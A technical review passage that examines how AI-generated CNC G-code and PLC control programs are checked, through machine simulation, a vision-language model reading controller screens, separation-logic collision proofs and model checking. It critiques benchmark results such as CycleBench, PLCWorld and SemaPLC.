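To detect collisions, the simulator must also track the machine parts that should never touch anything. *Swept volumes*, a description by the simulation software maker MachineWorks, explains that the company's programs compute the sweep of the holder and machine parts as well as the tool, and that five-axis machining alone took eight years of development. If the sweep of the holder or a machine part overlaps a clamp, the table or the workpiece, there is a collision. *MillBill* leaves out holders and simulates a cutter whose shank continues upward without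 end. A deep pocket can therefore look perfect in the simulation even if a real holder, which is much wider than the cutter, would hit the wall.

Finally, the software compares the result with the design. *NC milling simulation and dimensional verification via dexel representation* describes an early method that calculates the error during the simulated cut and shows it in colour on the part. The method represents the part with dexels, which are columns that record where material begins and ends along a line. Some differences are unavoidable because, for example, a round cutter cannot make a sharp inside corner. *MillBill* labels such places as inherent and does not use its language model to try to fix them.

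### What simulation catches

Simulation is best at finding programs in which every line is valid but the result is wrong. In one of *MillBill*'s tests, the agent built on GPT-6 Astra left excess material over most of a part. In another, it cut into cylindrical bosses that should have remained. Rules that check individual commands would have missed both faults because each command was valid.

Modern Machine Shop's *G-Code Simulation Ensures Precise Machining of Large Parts* reports that Elliott Group, which makes compressors and turbines, scrapped 27 parts in 2010 because of programming errors. Most involved gouges or tool holders that did not clear the part. In some cases, the tool had crossed the part at rapid speed. The company then installed Vericut, which simulates the whole machine from the final G-code. In 2013 it lost no parts to programming errors, although output had tripled.

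The drop is too large to be chance, though the company may have changed other things in those three years, and the article reads as a success story for the software. The faults were of the kind that simulation detects. Elliott's earlier CAM software checked only the toolpath before post-processing, so it could not have found errors that the post-processor introduced.

Simulation still needs some rules, because comparing the final shape with the intended part misses some errors. If a program uses a rapid move to remove metal that was going to be removed anyway, the simulated part comes out right even though the real cutter would probably break. The simulated part also comes out right when M3, the command that starts the spindle, is missing, because a simple geometric simulator removes metal wherever the tool goes, whether or not the spindle is turning. Šket and colleagues planted both errors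 in their test program. A simulator has to flag them during the run.

| Fault | GLLM's checks as described | Machine simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown command, such as G022 | Catch it | Catches it if it reproduces the controller's dialect |
| Square cut 50 mm deep instead of 5 mm | Miss it | Catches it |
| Corners visited in the wrong order | Miss it if they compare only corners | Catches it |
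| Spindle never started | Have no rule for it | Needs a separate rule |
| Holder hits the wall of a deep pocket | Miss it | Catches it if the model includes the holder |
| Rapid move through a clamp | Miss it unless another rule happens to flag the move | Catches it if the clamp is where the model puts it |
| Wrong length in the machine's tool table | Miss it | Catches it only if it uses that table |
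| Cutter bends under load | Miss it | Misses it unless it also models forces |

### What simulation leaves out

A geometric simulator treats the cutter as perfectly stiff, but a real cutter bends under load, and how much it bends depends heavily on how far it sticks out of the holder. For a plain rod with a force F at its tip, the deflection is F·L³/(3·E·I), where L is the free length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the diameter. A 10 mm carbide rod that sticks out 40 mm bends about 0.014 mm under 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg. At 80 mm it bends eight times as far, about 0.12 mm, which is more than *MillBill*'s tolerance. A real cutter bends further than a plain rod because its grooves remove material.

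Simulators can approximate the effect of cutter bending. In *Simulation of NC machining with cutter deflection*, Leu, Lu and Blackmore calculate how far the cutter bends, deform its swept volume accordingly and subtract the deformed shape from the workpiece. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the cutting force, which varies with the alloy, the sharpness of the tool and the amount of metal being cut. *MillBill* does not use the forces from its power estimate in its simulation of the finished shape.

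Vibration is harder to predict, because the same cut can be stable on one machine and chatter on another, depending on the stiffness of the spindle, the holder and the clamping. Heat can also cause errors that a simulation at constant temperature would not show. An aluminium part 500 mm long grows by about 0.12 mm when it warms by 10 °C, so a feature cut to the right size in a warm part can be out of tolerance once it cools.

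Adding more physics to a simulation would not help it detect a clamp that the operator has put in the wrong place. According to Modern Machine Shop, Vericut imports the clamps, fixtures and holders from the CAM system, and these must be in the correct position. If the operator then fits a clamp 20 mm to one side, the setup on the machine is no longer the one that was simulated. Vericut lets users define near-miss zones around components, which helps with small differences. However, a 5 mm zone would not cover a 20 mm mistake, and a 25 mm zone would flag many safe moves.

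### A model that reads the program and the screen

A checker can get information about the real machine by reading its display. Hashem Pour, Mahjourian and Nguyen tested this in *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (December 2025). They gave GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that accepts text and images), a short G-code program and a screenshot from a lathe's controller. The model had to read three indicator lights. One shows whether the collet, the sleeve that grips the workpiece, is closed. The other two show whether the machine has found its reference positions in X and Z.

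The prompt stated the rules that connect the program to the lights. Starting the spindle requires a closed collet, and moving along an axis requires a reference for that axis. For each pair, the model had to report the state of the lights, whether the G-code was valid, and whether it was compatible with the machine's state.

The test set had 16 pairs, half with valid programs and half with faulty ones. The researchers ran the test with and without seven worked examples in the prompt, and with and without an extra crop of the part of the screen with the lights. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16. Its last column, calculated from the researchers' list of the pairs, is the score for always giving the more common answer.

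| Item | No examples | No examples, crop | Examples | Examples, crop | Always the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collet closed | 11 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| X reference | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Z reference | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| G-code valid | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Program fits machine state | 11 | 10 | 12 | 12 | – |

The worked examples helped with the reference lights but not with the collet light, where correct answers fell from 11 to 5. The researchers suggest this is because the collet light differs from the others in size and appearance. Chance may also have played a part, since there were few cases and random guessing would get 5 or fewer right about one time in ten. No setup was best for everything. The one that read the X light correctly 15 times out of 16 read the collet light correctly only half the time.

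These scores also combine two errors with very different consequences. Someone loses a minute checking if the model classifies a closed collet as open, but the spindle may start with a loose workpiece if it classifies an open collet as closed. A useful test of a checker would report the two error rates separately.

The model did best at judging the G-code, but most of the faults there were simple: unknown commands, a feed command without a number, and a non-numeric coordinate. Ordinary rules can catch these every time. Checking the lights doesn't necessarily require a vision model either. The controller switches on each light using a signal that shows whether the axis has its reference. Where the manufacturer gives access to that signal, a few lines of conventional software could apply the same rules. Reading the screen makes more sense on older or closed controllers, or as an aid for students,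 which is close to the use the researchers have in mind.

A newer model would probably read the lights better. But testing can only estimate a learned checker's error rate on cases like those in the test. Even 15 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 at its least random setting, which makes its answers more repeatable but no more accurate, and they warn that small changes to the prompt can change its reasoning. An engineer can inspect a rule such as "no spindle start with an open collet" and know what it will do for every possible input, but can't determine by inspection how GPT-4.1 will interpret a new screenshot.

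Learned checkers can still be useful where errors do little harm. *CNCGEN* trains one to predict the results of its grid simulation and uses these predictions as feedback while training the model that plans the machining. It uses the simulation itself for the geometric scores it reports.

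## What does a formal proof about a toolpath establish?

A formal proof uses fixed rules of logic to show that, under written assumptions about the machine, a program will never do some forbidden thing, whereas tests can only estimate how often a checker errs. *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs* (Lee, preprint, May 2026) sets out such a proof for milling programs, where the forbidden thing is a collision. Lee's follow-up, *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, adds a language model that keeps revising its program until the proof succeeds.

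### Space as computer memory

Computer scientists developed separation logic to reason about programs whose parts share memory, where a common bug is that two parts use the same address without coordinating. Its central operator is written as an asterisk. P * Q means that the memory splits into two regions with no address in common, and that P is true of one and Q of the other. If P and Q both need the same address, the statement is false.

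Lee treats the inside of a milling machine as a memory of this kind. A grid divides the space into small cubes, and each cube's coordinates are its address. Each cube has one of four labels: tool, stock (workpiece metal not yet cut away), environment (clamps and other fixtures) or empty. Two objects can't own the same cube, so a collision becomes a logical contradiction, which Lee calls a "spatial data race".

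A parser first reads the G-code and lists the cubes that the tool needs for each move, known as the move's footprint. A prover then compares each footprint with the current labels:

```
rapid move (G0):    every cube in the footprint must be empty,
                    apart from those the tool already occupies
cutting move (G1):  every cube in the footprint must be empty or stock,
                    apart from those the tool already occupies
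```

After a cutting move, the prover relabels the stock in the footprint as empty, so later moves can use that space.

For a cutting move, the parser lists the cubes along a straight line. For a rapid move, it lists every cube in the box whose opposite corners are the start and the destination, because some machines follow a dog-leg path. If the tool moves from X0 Y0 to X100 Y50 at constant height, a clamp anywhere in that 100 × 50 mm rectangle makes the move fail the check, even on a machine that would travel along the diagonal and miss the clamp. The result therefore holds for every route on which no axis overshoots or reverses, whereas a simulation normally follows one route.

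### The padded footprint

The parser builds the footprint with an operation called the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of another:

```
A ⊕ B     = all sums a + b, with a from A and b from B
footprint = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin
```

The path is the set of cubes that the tool's centre passes through. The tool is a set of offsets from that centre. The margin is a further set of offsets, up to a chosen distance in every direction, to allow for errors such as servo lag, spindle runout and bending of the tool.

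For example, a tool with a 5 mm radius moves along X past a clamp in a grid of 1 mm cubes. The clamp's near edge is at Y = 45, so its first cube has the Y coordinate 45.

| Tool centre | Margin | Y coordinates of the footprint | Shared with the clamp | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y39 | None | 34 to 44 | None | Accepted |
| Y39 | 2 mm | 32 to 46 | 45 and 46 | Rejected |
| Y37 | 2 mm | 30 to 44 | None | Accepted |

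At Y39, a perfectly accurate machine would miss the clamp by 1 mm. The rejection is right only if the real machine can be more than 1 mm off, which the logic cannot establish. The user chooses the margin. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* describes the prover's feedback as free of false positives, but both the margin and the box for rapid moves can block programs that would have run safely.

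Rounding to the grid reduces the clearance that a margin guarantees. The parser separately rounds the coordinates of the tool's position and the tool's shape down to whole cubes. If the cutter has a radius of 5.5 mm and its centre is at Y39.9, the parser turns these into 5 and 39, so without a margin the footprint ends at 44 and the move passes. The real cutter reaches 45.4, which is 0.4 mm inside the clamp. With a 2 mm margin the prover would reject this move, but on this grid the margin guarantees only a little over 1 mm of real clearance for moves parallel to an axis, and less for slanted ones.

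Corner smoothing uses up more of the margin. LinuxCNC has a mode that keeps up speed no matter how far the tool strays from the programmed points, and no fixed margin is certain to be enough in that mode.

The papers also leave unclear how many times the margin applies. Lee's original paper defines it but leaves it out of the printed algorithm. The follow-up includes it in the footprint and also describes padding the fixtures before the prover receives them. Taken literally, this counts the margin twice. The clamp would then begin at 43, the prover would reject the move at Y37 as well, and the tool would have to stay at Y35 or below.

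### From a failed proof to a new draft

When a proof fails, the prover knows exactly which cubes the tool and the fixture both need. There may be thousands, too many to put in a prompt, so the follow-up reduces them to the smallest box that contains them all. If the clamp in the example extends from X60 to X80, from Y45 to Y60 and from Z0 to Z15, the conflict box for the move at Y39 is:

```
X 60 to 80,  Y 45 to 46,  Z 0 to 15
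```

The language model receives this box with the line that failed, the original request, its previous draft and an instruction to route around the box, perhaps by lifting the tool first. It writes a new draft, and the parser and prover run again on that draft.

This is much more useful than a bare "collision detected", but the box can mislead the model because it covers only the overlap and not the whole clamp. Moving the tool to Y54 would keep even the padded footprint out of the box but put the cutter in the middle of the clamp. The prover would catch this, but the model would need another attempt. The model also needs to know about the margin, because without it a cutter with a 5 mm radius at Y39 already stays clear of Y45. The follow-up's prompt deals with this by giving the model enlarged fixture dimensions from the start.

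A more serious difficulty is that the easiest repair can be wrong. Moving the cut from Y39 to Y37 lets the proof succeed, but if the drawing puts the slot at Y39, the slot is now 2 mm out of place. The right fix might be to move the clamp, which no edit to the G-code can do. GLLM stops after a set number of attempts, but this loop ends only when the proof succeeds. If the drawing calls for a hole underneath a clamp, the model can therefore finish only by departing from the drawing.

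### "Correct by construction"

In software engineering, a program is correct by construction if its author derives it from the specification in small steps and proves each one. In Lee's loop, the language model instead generates a candidate, which the prover accepts or rejects. That could still give a strong guarantee, but only for what is in the specification, which here covers little more than collisions.

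The final condition in Lee's proof is "the tool is at its last position" * true, where "true" allows anything in the remaining cubes. An empty program satisfies this condition, as does the version of the slot program that cuts only air. The Cluj-Napoca program would satisfy it even without its pocket. The cutting rule lets the tool remove any stock, so a program that milled the whole block into chips would also pass if it never touched a fixture. A slot cut 20 mm deep instead of 2 mm passes unless the cutter reaches the table.

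The logic could express a stronger condition that lists the cubes that must still be stock at the end. Checking a tolerance of 0.1 mm this way would take cubes no larger than 0.1 mm. A workspace of 600 × 400 × 400 mm contains 96 million cubes of 1 mm and 96 billion of 0.1 mm. Lee's original paper suggests matching the grid to the machine's smallest step, which would mean 96 quadrillion cubes if that step is 0.001 mm. Software can store large uniform regions compactly, but the follow-up paper lists the growth in the number of cubes among the problems still to solve.

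A stronger final condition would also expose a fault in how the follow-up combines the margin with cutting. The margin enlarges the modelled tool, which makes the check stricter for fixtures. But the cutting rule removes all the stock in the enlarged footprint, including metal that the real tool never reaches. Suppose a 10 mm cutter mills two parallel slots centred at Y20 and Y33, leaving a 3 mm rib between them. With a 2 mm margin, each cut takes another 2 mm off the rib in the prover's map, so the rib disappears from the map. The prover then accepts a rapid move straight across from one slot to the other, and the real cutter hits the rib at full speed.

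Removing only the metal that the bare tool cuts would keep the rib in the map, but the prover would then reject a normal retraction. The slot program ends its cut by lifting the tool out of the slot with a rapid move, and the padded footprint of that lift overlaps the slot's walls. A working version would need separate footprints for testing clearance and for removing metal, with an exception for withdrawing along a fresh cut.

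Tool holders are also a problem, because the label "tool" does not distinguish the cutting edges from the rest. If the user leaves the holder out of the tool's shape, the prover can't detect the holder's collisions. If the user includes it, the cutting rule lets the holder pass through the wall of a deep pocket as though it could cut metal.

Finally, the proof covers only a small part of G-code: variable assignments, rapid moves and straight cutting moves. It leaves out arcs, tool changes and starting the spindle. The published rules therefore don't cover the line G43 H1 Z5 in the slot program, and a parser extended to read it would still depend on a correct tool table.

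### Clamps taken from a part file

A proof can rule out a collision with a clamp only if the prover's input includes the clamp's position. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* proposes extracting this information automatically from a STEP file, a standard format for exchanging CAD models. It includes a short Python script for doing this and part of the script's output, which lists a cylinder with a radius of 20 mm centred at X = −245 and Z = −100. The paper presents this cylinder as a fixture and attributes the two clamps in the language model's prompt to the same kind of extraction.

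The file's name identifies it as one of NIST's test models. According to NIST's *MBE PMI Validation and Conformance Testing Project*, these models test how well CAD software handles dimensions and tolerances, and each model in this file's series uses one of five part geometries. NIST notes that models 02 and 04 fit together as an assembly, but this file is model 01. The "fixture" is therefore almost certainly a feature of the part itself, such as a hole or a rounded edge.

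If that cylinder is a hole and the software labels it as a fixture, the prover will reject the moves that machine it. The real clamps are missing from the file, so the prover will accept a move that passes through them.

The script could not tell the two apart in any case. It reports each surface's type, and for cylinders also a radius and a centre, but not whether the metal is inside or outside the curve. It gives no length or direction for a cylinder and no position for a flat face, and most clamps consist mainly of flat faces. The example may only be meant to show that software can read geometry from a STEP file, which it does. A usable system would need a model of the whole setup, with each body labelled as part, stock or fixture.

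### What exists so far

Neither of Lee's papers reports a working prover, a success rate for the repair loop or a test on a machine. The follow-up says that "comprehensive experimental validation remains an ongoing effort" and plans a comparison with Vericut. Its conclusion claims that the loop "guarantees physical safety without relying on human-in-the-loop validation", but neither paper supports that claim.

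The original paper's evidence on collisions is an example worked by hand. The workspace is a row of eleven cubes numbered 0 to 10, and the tool is a single point. Stock fills cubes 4 to 6 and a clamp fills 8 and 9. The tool moves rapidly from 0 to 3 and cuts from 3 to 6, and both moves pass. A rapid move from 6 to 9 then fails because it enters the clamp.

Even this small example does not quite work under the paper's own definitions. Before the first move, the prover has to confirm that cube 0 holds the tool and that cubes 1 to 3 are empty. Lee defines such a statement as true only when the memory consists of exactly the cubes it names. This statement names four of the memory's eleven cubes, so a prover that followed the definition literally would report a fault on a safe move. Adding "* true" to the statement, as in the final condition, would fix this.

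The slip is easy to fix, but anyone who programmed the prover and ran the example would have found it. Other researchers have gone further in using computers to check their reasoning about G-code. *Basic RS274 Coq and Why3 Semantics Proofs* (Sottile and Tekriwal, 2025) contains proofs about the meaning of basic commands in two proof-checking systems. *Design and implementation of a verified interpreter for additive manufacturing programs* (2024) describes a toolpath analyser for 3D printing whose developers started with hand-written code and then added formally verified components.

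### Proof and simulation

Lee presents the proof as a complement to simulation, and criticises simulation for giving only a high degree of confidence and for needing new tests whenever requirements change. The first criticism does not fit the machine simulators that shops use on finished G-code, which give the same answer every time for the same program and setup. The second applies to proofs too, since a changed program needs a new proof. Repeating a simulation also takes little machine time. Modern Machine Shop's *Verify CNC Program Correctness* describes desktop software that checks a new or modified program while the machine is busy with another job.

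Much like a simulator that divides space into cells, Lee's prover computes which cubes each move requires and checks for overlaps. The proof covers more because the box around rapid moves and the margin represent a range of possible movements. Simulators can approximate the margin with near-miss zones like those in Vericut.

Separation logic makes it possible to reuse results. Under its frame rule, a move proved safe in one region stays safe whatever happens in cubes it does not use. If an operator adds a clamp, the software only has to compare the clamp's cubes with the stored footprints. The same principle lets two tools work at once in separate regions. Where they share a region, Lee has each tool reserve it before entering. But the reservation exists only in the proof, so the tools can still collide unless the machine's own programs make one wait for the other.

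The clearest advantage of a proof over simulation is that it can cover many cases at once. One proof could show that a program is safe for every plate between 10 and 20 mm thick. Lee's parser loses this advantage because it replaces every variable with a number before the prover starts, so each thickness needs its own proof. The substitution keeps the calculation simple. It works for a milling program but not for a PLC program, whose runs vary with the sensor readings.

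A misplaced clamp invalidates both a proof and a simulation, so agreement between the two is no evidence that the clamp is in the right place. A simulator produces a picture in which a programmer may notice that a clamp is missing or that a hole in the part is labeled "fixture", while a prover that returns only "accepted" gives the programmer nothing to inspect.

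## Is factory control code safe once it compiles and passes verification?

What a PLC program does depends on its sensor readings, so a check has to cover every sequence of readings that could lead to harm. Compiling the program covers none of these sequences, because a compiler translates the code for the controller and rejects syntax errors and mismatched data types without running the program.

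### One scan too early

The program below is in structured text, a PLC language that looks like Pascal. It should run a motor only while someone holds the start button and the guard is closed.

```
PROGRAM GuardedMotor
VAR_INPUT   Start, GuardClosed : BOOL;   END_VAR
VAR_OUTPUT  Motor : BOOL;                END_VAR
VAR         GuardOpen : BOOL;            END_VAR
Motor := Start AND NOT GuardOpen;
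GuardOpen := NOT GuardClosed;
END_PROGRAM
```

A compiler accepts this program, but its two instructions are in the wrong order. The first uses GuardOpen before the second has updated it from the guard's switch, so the motor always responds to the previous scan's reading. In the first scan there is no previous reading, and GuardOpen has its default value, false. Suppose someone is already holding the button at power-up, and the guard closes just before the second scan:

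| Scan | Guard | GuardOpen when the scan begins | Motor | Motor with the instructions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open | False | On | Off |
| 2 | Closed | True | Off | On |
| 3 | Closed | False | On | On |

The motor starts in scan 1, one scan before the switch confirms that the guard is closed. Whenever the guard opens while the motor is running, the same fault keeps the motor on for an extra scan. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the typical length of a scan as 1 to 100 ms. A large motor barely turns in 10 ms, but a pulse that short can trigger a press that completes every stroke it starts. Swapping the two instructions removes the fault. Both versions give the same output by scan 3, so a test that checked only the final state could not distinguish them.

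### Searching every sequence of readings

The rule that the faulty program breaks is "whenever the guard is open, the motor is off". In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it reads:

```
G (¬GuardClosed → ¬Motor)
```

The G stands for "globally" and means that the part in brackets must hold at every moment, which here means at the end of every scan. A model checker looks for a run that breaks the rule. It lets the inputs take any values in each scan and works out how the program would respond. The example has two inputs, so each scan has four possible combinations. In the first scan, the rule is broken only when the button is pressed while the guard is open. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay.

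Larger programs have too many states to list, since a single 32-bit timer can hold over four billion values. Many tools instead turn the program into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. In a bounded search, the formula describes the first k scans:

```
start state  AND  scan 1  AND ... AND  scan k
             AND  the property fails in at least one of them
```

Any set of values that makes the formula true is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for the first k scans but may not hold after that. At 10 ms per scan, a search of 1,000 scans covers ten seconds and would miss a fault that appears when a 20-second timer runs out.

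A method called k-induction can extend the result to all scans. It has two parts:

```
base case:       no run of k scans from the start state breaks the property
inductive step:  no k scans that satisfy the property, begun in any state,
                 can lead to a scan that breaks it
```

If both hold, the property can never fail. The corrected motor program passes easily, because each scan computes the motor's output from the current guard reading, and no value stored earlier can affect it.

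The inductive step can fail for a safe program because it also considers states that the program never reaches. Suppose a signal travels to the motor through three stored bits, one per scan, and nothing ever sets the first bit. The motor never runs, but the step may begin with the third bit already set, which would let the motor start. Considering more consecutive scans would in principle rule this out, but in ESBMC, the model checker behind a recent family of PLC tools, the step can only prove properties that a single scan preserves. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) reports that ESBMC found the bugs in two sets of programs whose safety depends on a longer history, but could not prove any of the safe versions safe.

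### What PLCverif and ESBMC-PLC accept

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has used its open-source tool PLCverif in production since 2019 to check safety programs for accelerators. According to Dantas and colleagues, who are developing a competing tool, PLCverif found faults that manual review had missed. It reads Siemens's dialect of structured text but not ladder diagrams, the relay-circuit drawings in which many safety functions are written. Its default engine runs a bounded search. Another engine can prove properties for all scans and handles a wider range of temporal logic, but it can become very slow on programs with timers and large integers.

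ESBMC-PLC reads ladder diagrams directly. It supports a fixed set of elements, such as contacts, coils, timers and counters, and is designed to refuse programs that contain any others, because an approximate translation would verify a different program from the one drawn. On 241 test programs with known answers, it gave no wrong verdicts and proved 127 programs safe. ESBMC could prove only 2 of those 127 when it worked from C code produced by an ordinary PLC compiler. This strictness limits which programs ESBMC-PLC can check, and it accepted only 115 of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub repositories. ESBMC-PLC+ also reads structured text, but its developers report results for only one such program.

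One of the ladder programs ships with a commercial PLC board and controls the light in a stairwell. Dantas and colleagues first checked the property that the light is on only if the sensor detects motion or the manual switch is on. ESBMC-PLC found a counterexample two scans long, in which the motion has ended but the light is still on. The property was wrong, because a timer should keep the light on for 20 seconds after motion ends. The tool also warned about a real fault in the program, where pressing the button sets the manual switch to "on" but the next instruction in the same scan sets it back to "off", so the button can never turn on the light.

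### When a passed property means little

The single structured-text test in *ESBMC-PLC+* shows how easily a specification can go wrong. The program runs motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. The first property forbids both motors from running together and the second forbids B from running without A, so together they forbid B from ever running. The tool reports a violation of the second property when B takes over from A. Dantas and colleagues call this a safety defect that lasts one scan, but the program is meant to switch from A to B, and in the printed code B keeps running alone until someone presses stop.

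A program that never ran B would satisfy both properties, and a program that never switches on its motor satisfies "whenever the guard is open, the motor is off". Logicians call such results vacuous. The checking tool can also cause them. An earlier version of the ESBMC software ignored the timer in a traffic-light program, so the orange light was always off in its model and every safety property of that light held trivially.

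An engineer can test for this by asking the model checker whether the motor can ever run with the guard closed. If it never can, the safety result means little. Someone can also review the properties for errors. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, had PLC engineers audit an existing set of 117 programming tasks and found defects in the answer keys of 43. The defects included wrong constants, contradictory properties, and properties that would be true of any program.

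A correct and informative property can also miss the hazard that hurts someone. In the corrected motor program, suppose the start button jams while the guard is open and an operator is clearing a blockage. The motor starts as soon as someone closes the guard. This doesn't break the rule, which only applies while the guard is open. The rule also covers the PLC's output, not the shaft, and a heavy blade can keep spinning for many seconds after its motor loses power.

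Each hazard needs its own property. One could require a fresh press of the button after the guard closes, and the other could require the guard to stay locked until a sensor reports zero speed. A model checker can test these properties once someone has written them down, but identifying them takes a hazard analysis of the machine.

### How often AI code compiles but misbehaves

In 2024, Fakih and colleagues presented LLM4PLC, which sends errors from a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker back to the language model so it can correct its draft. They reported that the success rate rose from 47% to 72%. The language models they used are now obsolete, and later studies define success differently, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

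In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often code from newer models compiles but behaves incorrectly. Their benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 structured-text tasks. To define the expected behaviour, they collected existing programs from GitHub and earlier research, ran them on chosen inputs and recorded all outputs after every scan. Language models helped write the task descriptions and choose the inputs, but the recorded outputs came only from running the programs. Two PLC engineers compared the descriptions with the code. A generated program passes only if it reproduces every recorded output in every scan.

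A pass therefore shows that the generated program matches an existing program on the inputs tested, and the typical task has only one scenario of 15 scans. If the existing program had a safety fault that the engineers overlooked, a generated program would have to reproduce it to pass.

Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.6-27B, attempted every task in four baseline configurations, giving 9,632 outcomes. In one configuration, the model wrote the program directly. The others were adaptations of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC (a team of AI agents that plan, write and debug) and AutoPLC (which supplies examples for a particular vendor's controllers).

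| Configuration | Compiles | Passes execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct generation | 84.93% | 74.63% |
| Agents4PLC, adapted | 88.21% | 76.33% |
| LLM4PLC, adapted | 90.53% | 74.42% |
| AutoPLC, adapted | 72.30% | 62.92% |
| All four baselines | 83.99% | 72.07% |
| CycleGen | 94.89% | 83.31% |

About one in seven programs that compiled then failed in execution. Correcting compiler errors is not enough, because code from the adapted LLM4PLC compiled more often than directly generated code but passed execution no more often. The table doesn't show whether model checking helps, because the adaptations left it out.

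With direct generation, GPT-5.5 passed 84.39% of tasks and the much older GPT-4o passed 72.76%, but for both models the pass rate was about 12 points below the compile rate. Program length mattered more than the choice of model. Pass rates for direct generation fell from 87% on tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80, and many factory programs are far longer than that.

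Some of the faults are much like the guard example. In one program, a light should come on when a sensor detects motion, but the code called its timer before passing it the new sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late. In another, GPT-4o's code was supposed to shift four stored bits by one place, but it copied them in the wrong order, so one new value overwrote all four. A reset two scans later set every bit to zero and hid the mistake.

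Chen and colleagues also tested how many faults a less frequent check would miss. They took 157 programs, generated by five models, that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Checking only the last scan of each scenario missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan missed 34. Tests on real equipment could miss faults in the same way if they record outputs only now and then.

Their own method, CycleGen, has the model write five programs, corrects those that don't compile, runs the rest against tests that the same model wrote beforehand, and picks the best. It raised the pass rate from 74.63% to 83.31% but used over nine times as many tokens as direct generation. More than half of the gain came from writing five programs and taking the first that passed an initial compiler check. Choosing by test results added 1.62 points. The share of CycleGen's programs that compiled was still 11.59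 points higher than the share that passed, so compilation was no better a guide to behaviour than before.

### Programs in a simulated plant

CycleBench fixes the inputs in advance, but in a factory the program's outputs affect what its sensors read next. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the axes, grippers and workpieces according to the outputs and computes the next sensor readings. A program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then lifts may work when the gripper is fast. If the gripper is slower but still within its specification, the lift rises without the workpiece.

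The benchmark has 100 tasks in motion control and material handling, based on real industrial programs and documents. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different device speeds or starting positions, which gives 473 cases in total. Easy tasks involve one basic function, while hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment. Six models each wrote three programs per task without feedback. The last two columns below combine the published counts for motion control and material handling.

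| Model | Task success | Success on hard tasks | Executed runs with a safety violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 24.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 1.2% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 0% | 26.5% |

Safety violations included conflicting commands, collisions and operation without a required interlock. They occurred even in some runs that finished the job, including 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758 successful runs. A test of the end result alone would have passed those 71. Of the 2,429 runs that missed a deadline, only 45 succeeded when the final deadline was doubled, so most failed programs were not just slow.

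Hard tasks also have many more inputs and outputs, so their size may partly explain the lower scores. The simulated plant does not model contact forces, and Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from real equipment. Neither benchmark included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which might do much better.

Kim and colleagues also ran adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC with GPT-5.5. The adapted versions had success rates of 52.9% to 63.0%, compared with 61.1% for a matching run without them. None of the differences from that run was statistically clear.

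In one task, a program from Agents4PLC had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. An input, X22, turns on once the receiver has the workpiece, but the program treated it as "ready to receive" and waited for it before opening the gripper. The program passed verification because the AI-written properties contained the same mistake and the model checker treated X22 as an input that could turn on at any time. In the simulated plant, X22 could turn on only after the release, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans of every run. This failure was harmless because the workpiece was never dropped. To catch it, a model checker would need a description of the plant and a property requiring that the workpiece eventually arrives.

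The other results from Agents4PLC are also weak evidence for its checks. The model checker ran out of time on 69 of the 100 tasks. It verified 11 programs, which succeeded in 37 of 40 runs. Another 14 programs violated their properties but succeeded at almost the same rate, in 49 of 53 runs. The properties may have been wrong, or the violations may have required sensor readings that the plant never produces. None of these 25 programs caused a safety violation in the plant, so most of the danger lay in programs that the model checker could not finish checking.

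### SemaPLC's gates

In SemaPLC, from the appliance maker Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA, separate software, not the AI, decides when a program is finished. The AI reviews its draft against a checklist, compiles it, and runs a test copy while setting inputs and watching outputs. The separate software accepts the program only if the logs show that the current version passed every required check. Any edit cancels all earlier results. Each check allows two repair attempts, after which SemaPLC can report the task as incomplete.

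In one test, a control program for a coking refinery was supposed to set a control value to 500 for low flow and 2,500 for a faulty sensor. SemaPLC's draft compiled, but in the test run it set the value to 2,500 for low flow, and the AI corrected the program. Across 65 such tasks, which involve adding code to an existing project, Tu and colleagues compared the programs' outputs with those of hidden reference programs. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100 over seven models, and the best competing system averaged 31.4. In a separate experiment with one model, adding the test runs to the other checks raised the score from 43.7 to 54.1, while the share of programs that compiled hardly changed.

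On the 117 smaller tasks, SemaPLC had a "verified pass" rate of 72.6%, against 63.9% for Agents4PLC. A program counts as a verified pass if it satisfies at least 80% of its properties. Tasks have about five properties on average, so a program could pass while violating one of them, possibly the guard rule. The measure can also be too strict, because it counts inconclusive results as failures. In a separate sample of SemaPLC's output, PLCverif's results were inconclusive for all 174 properties of programs with on-delay timers.

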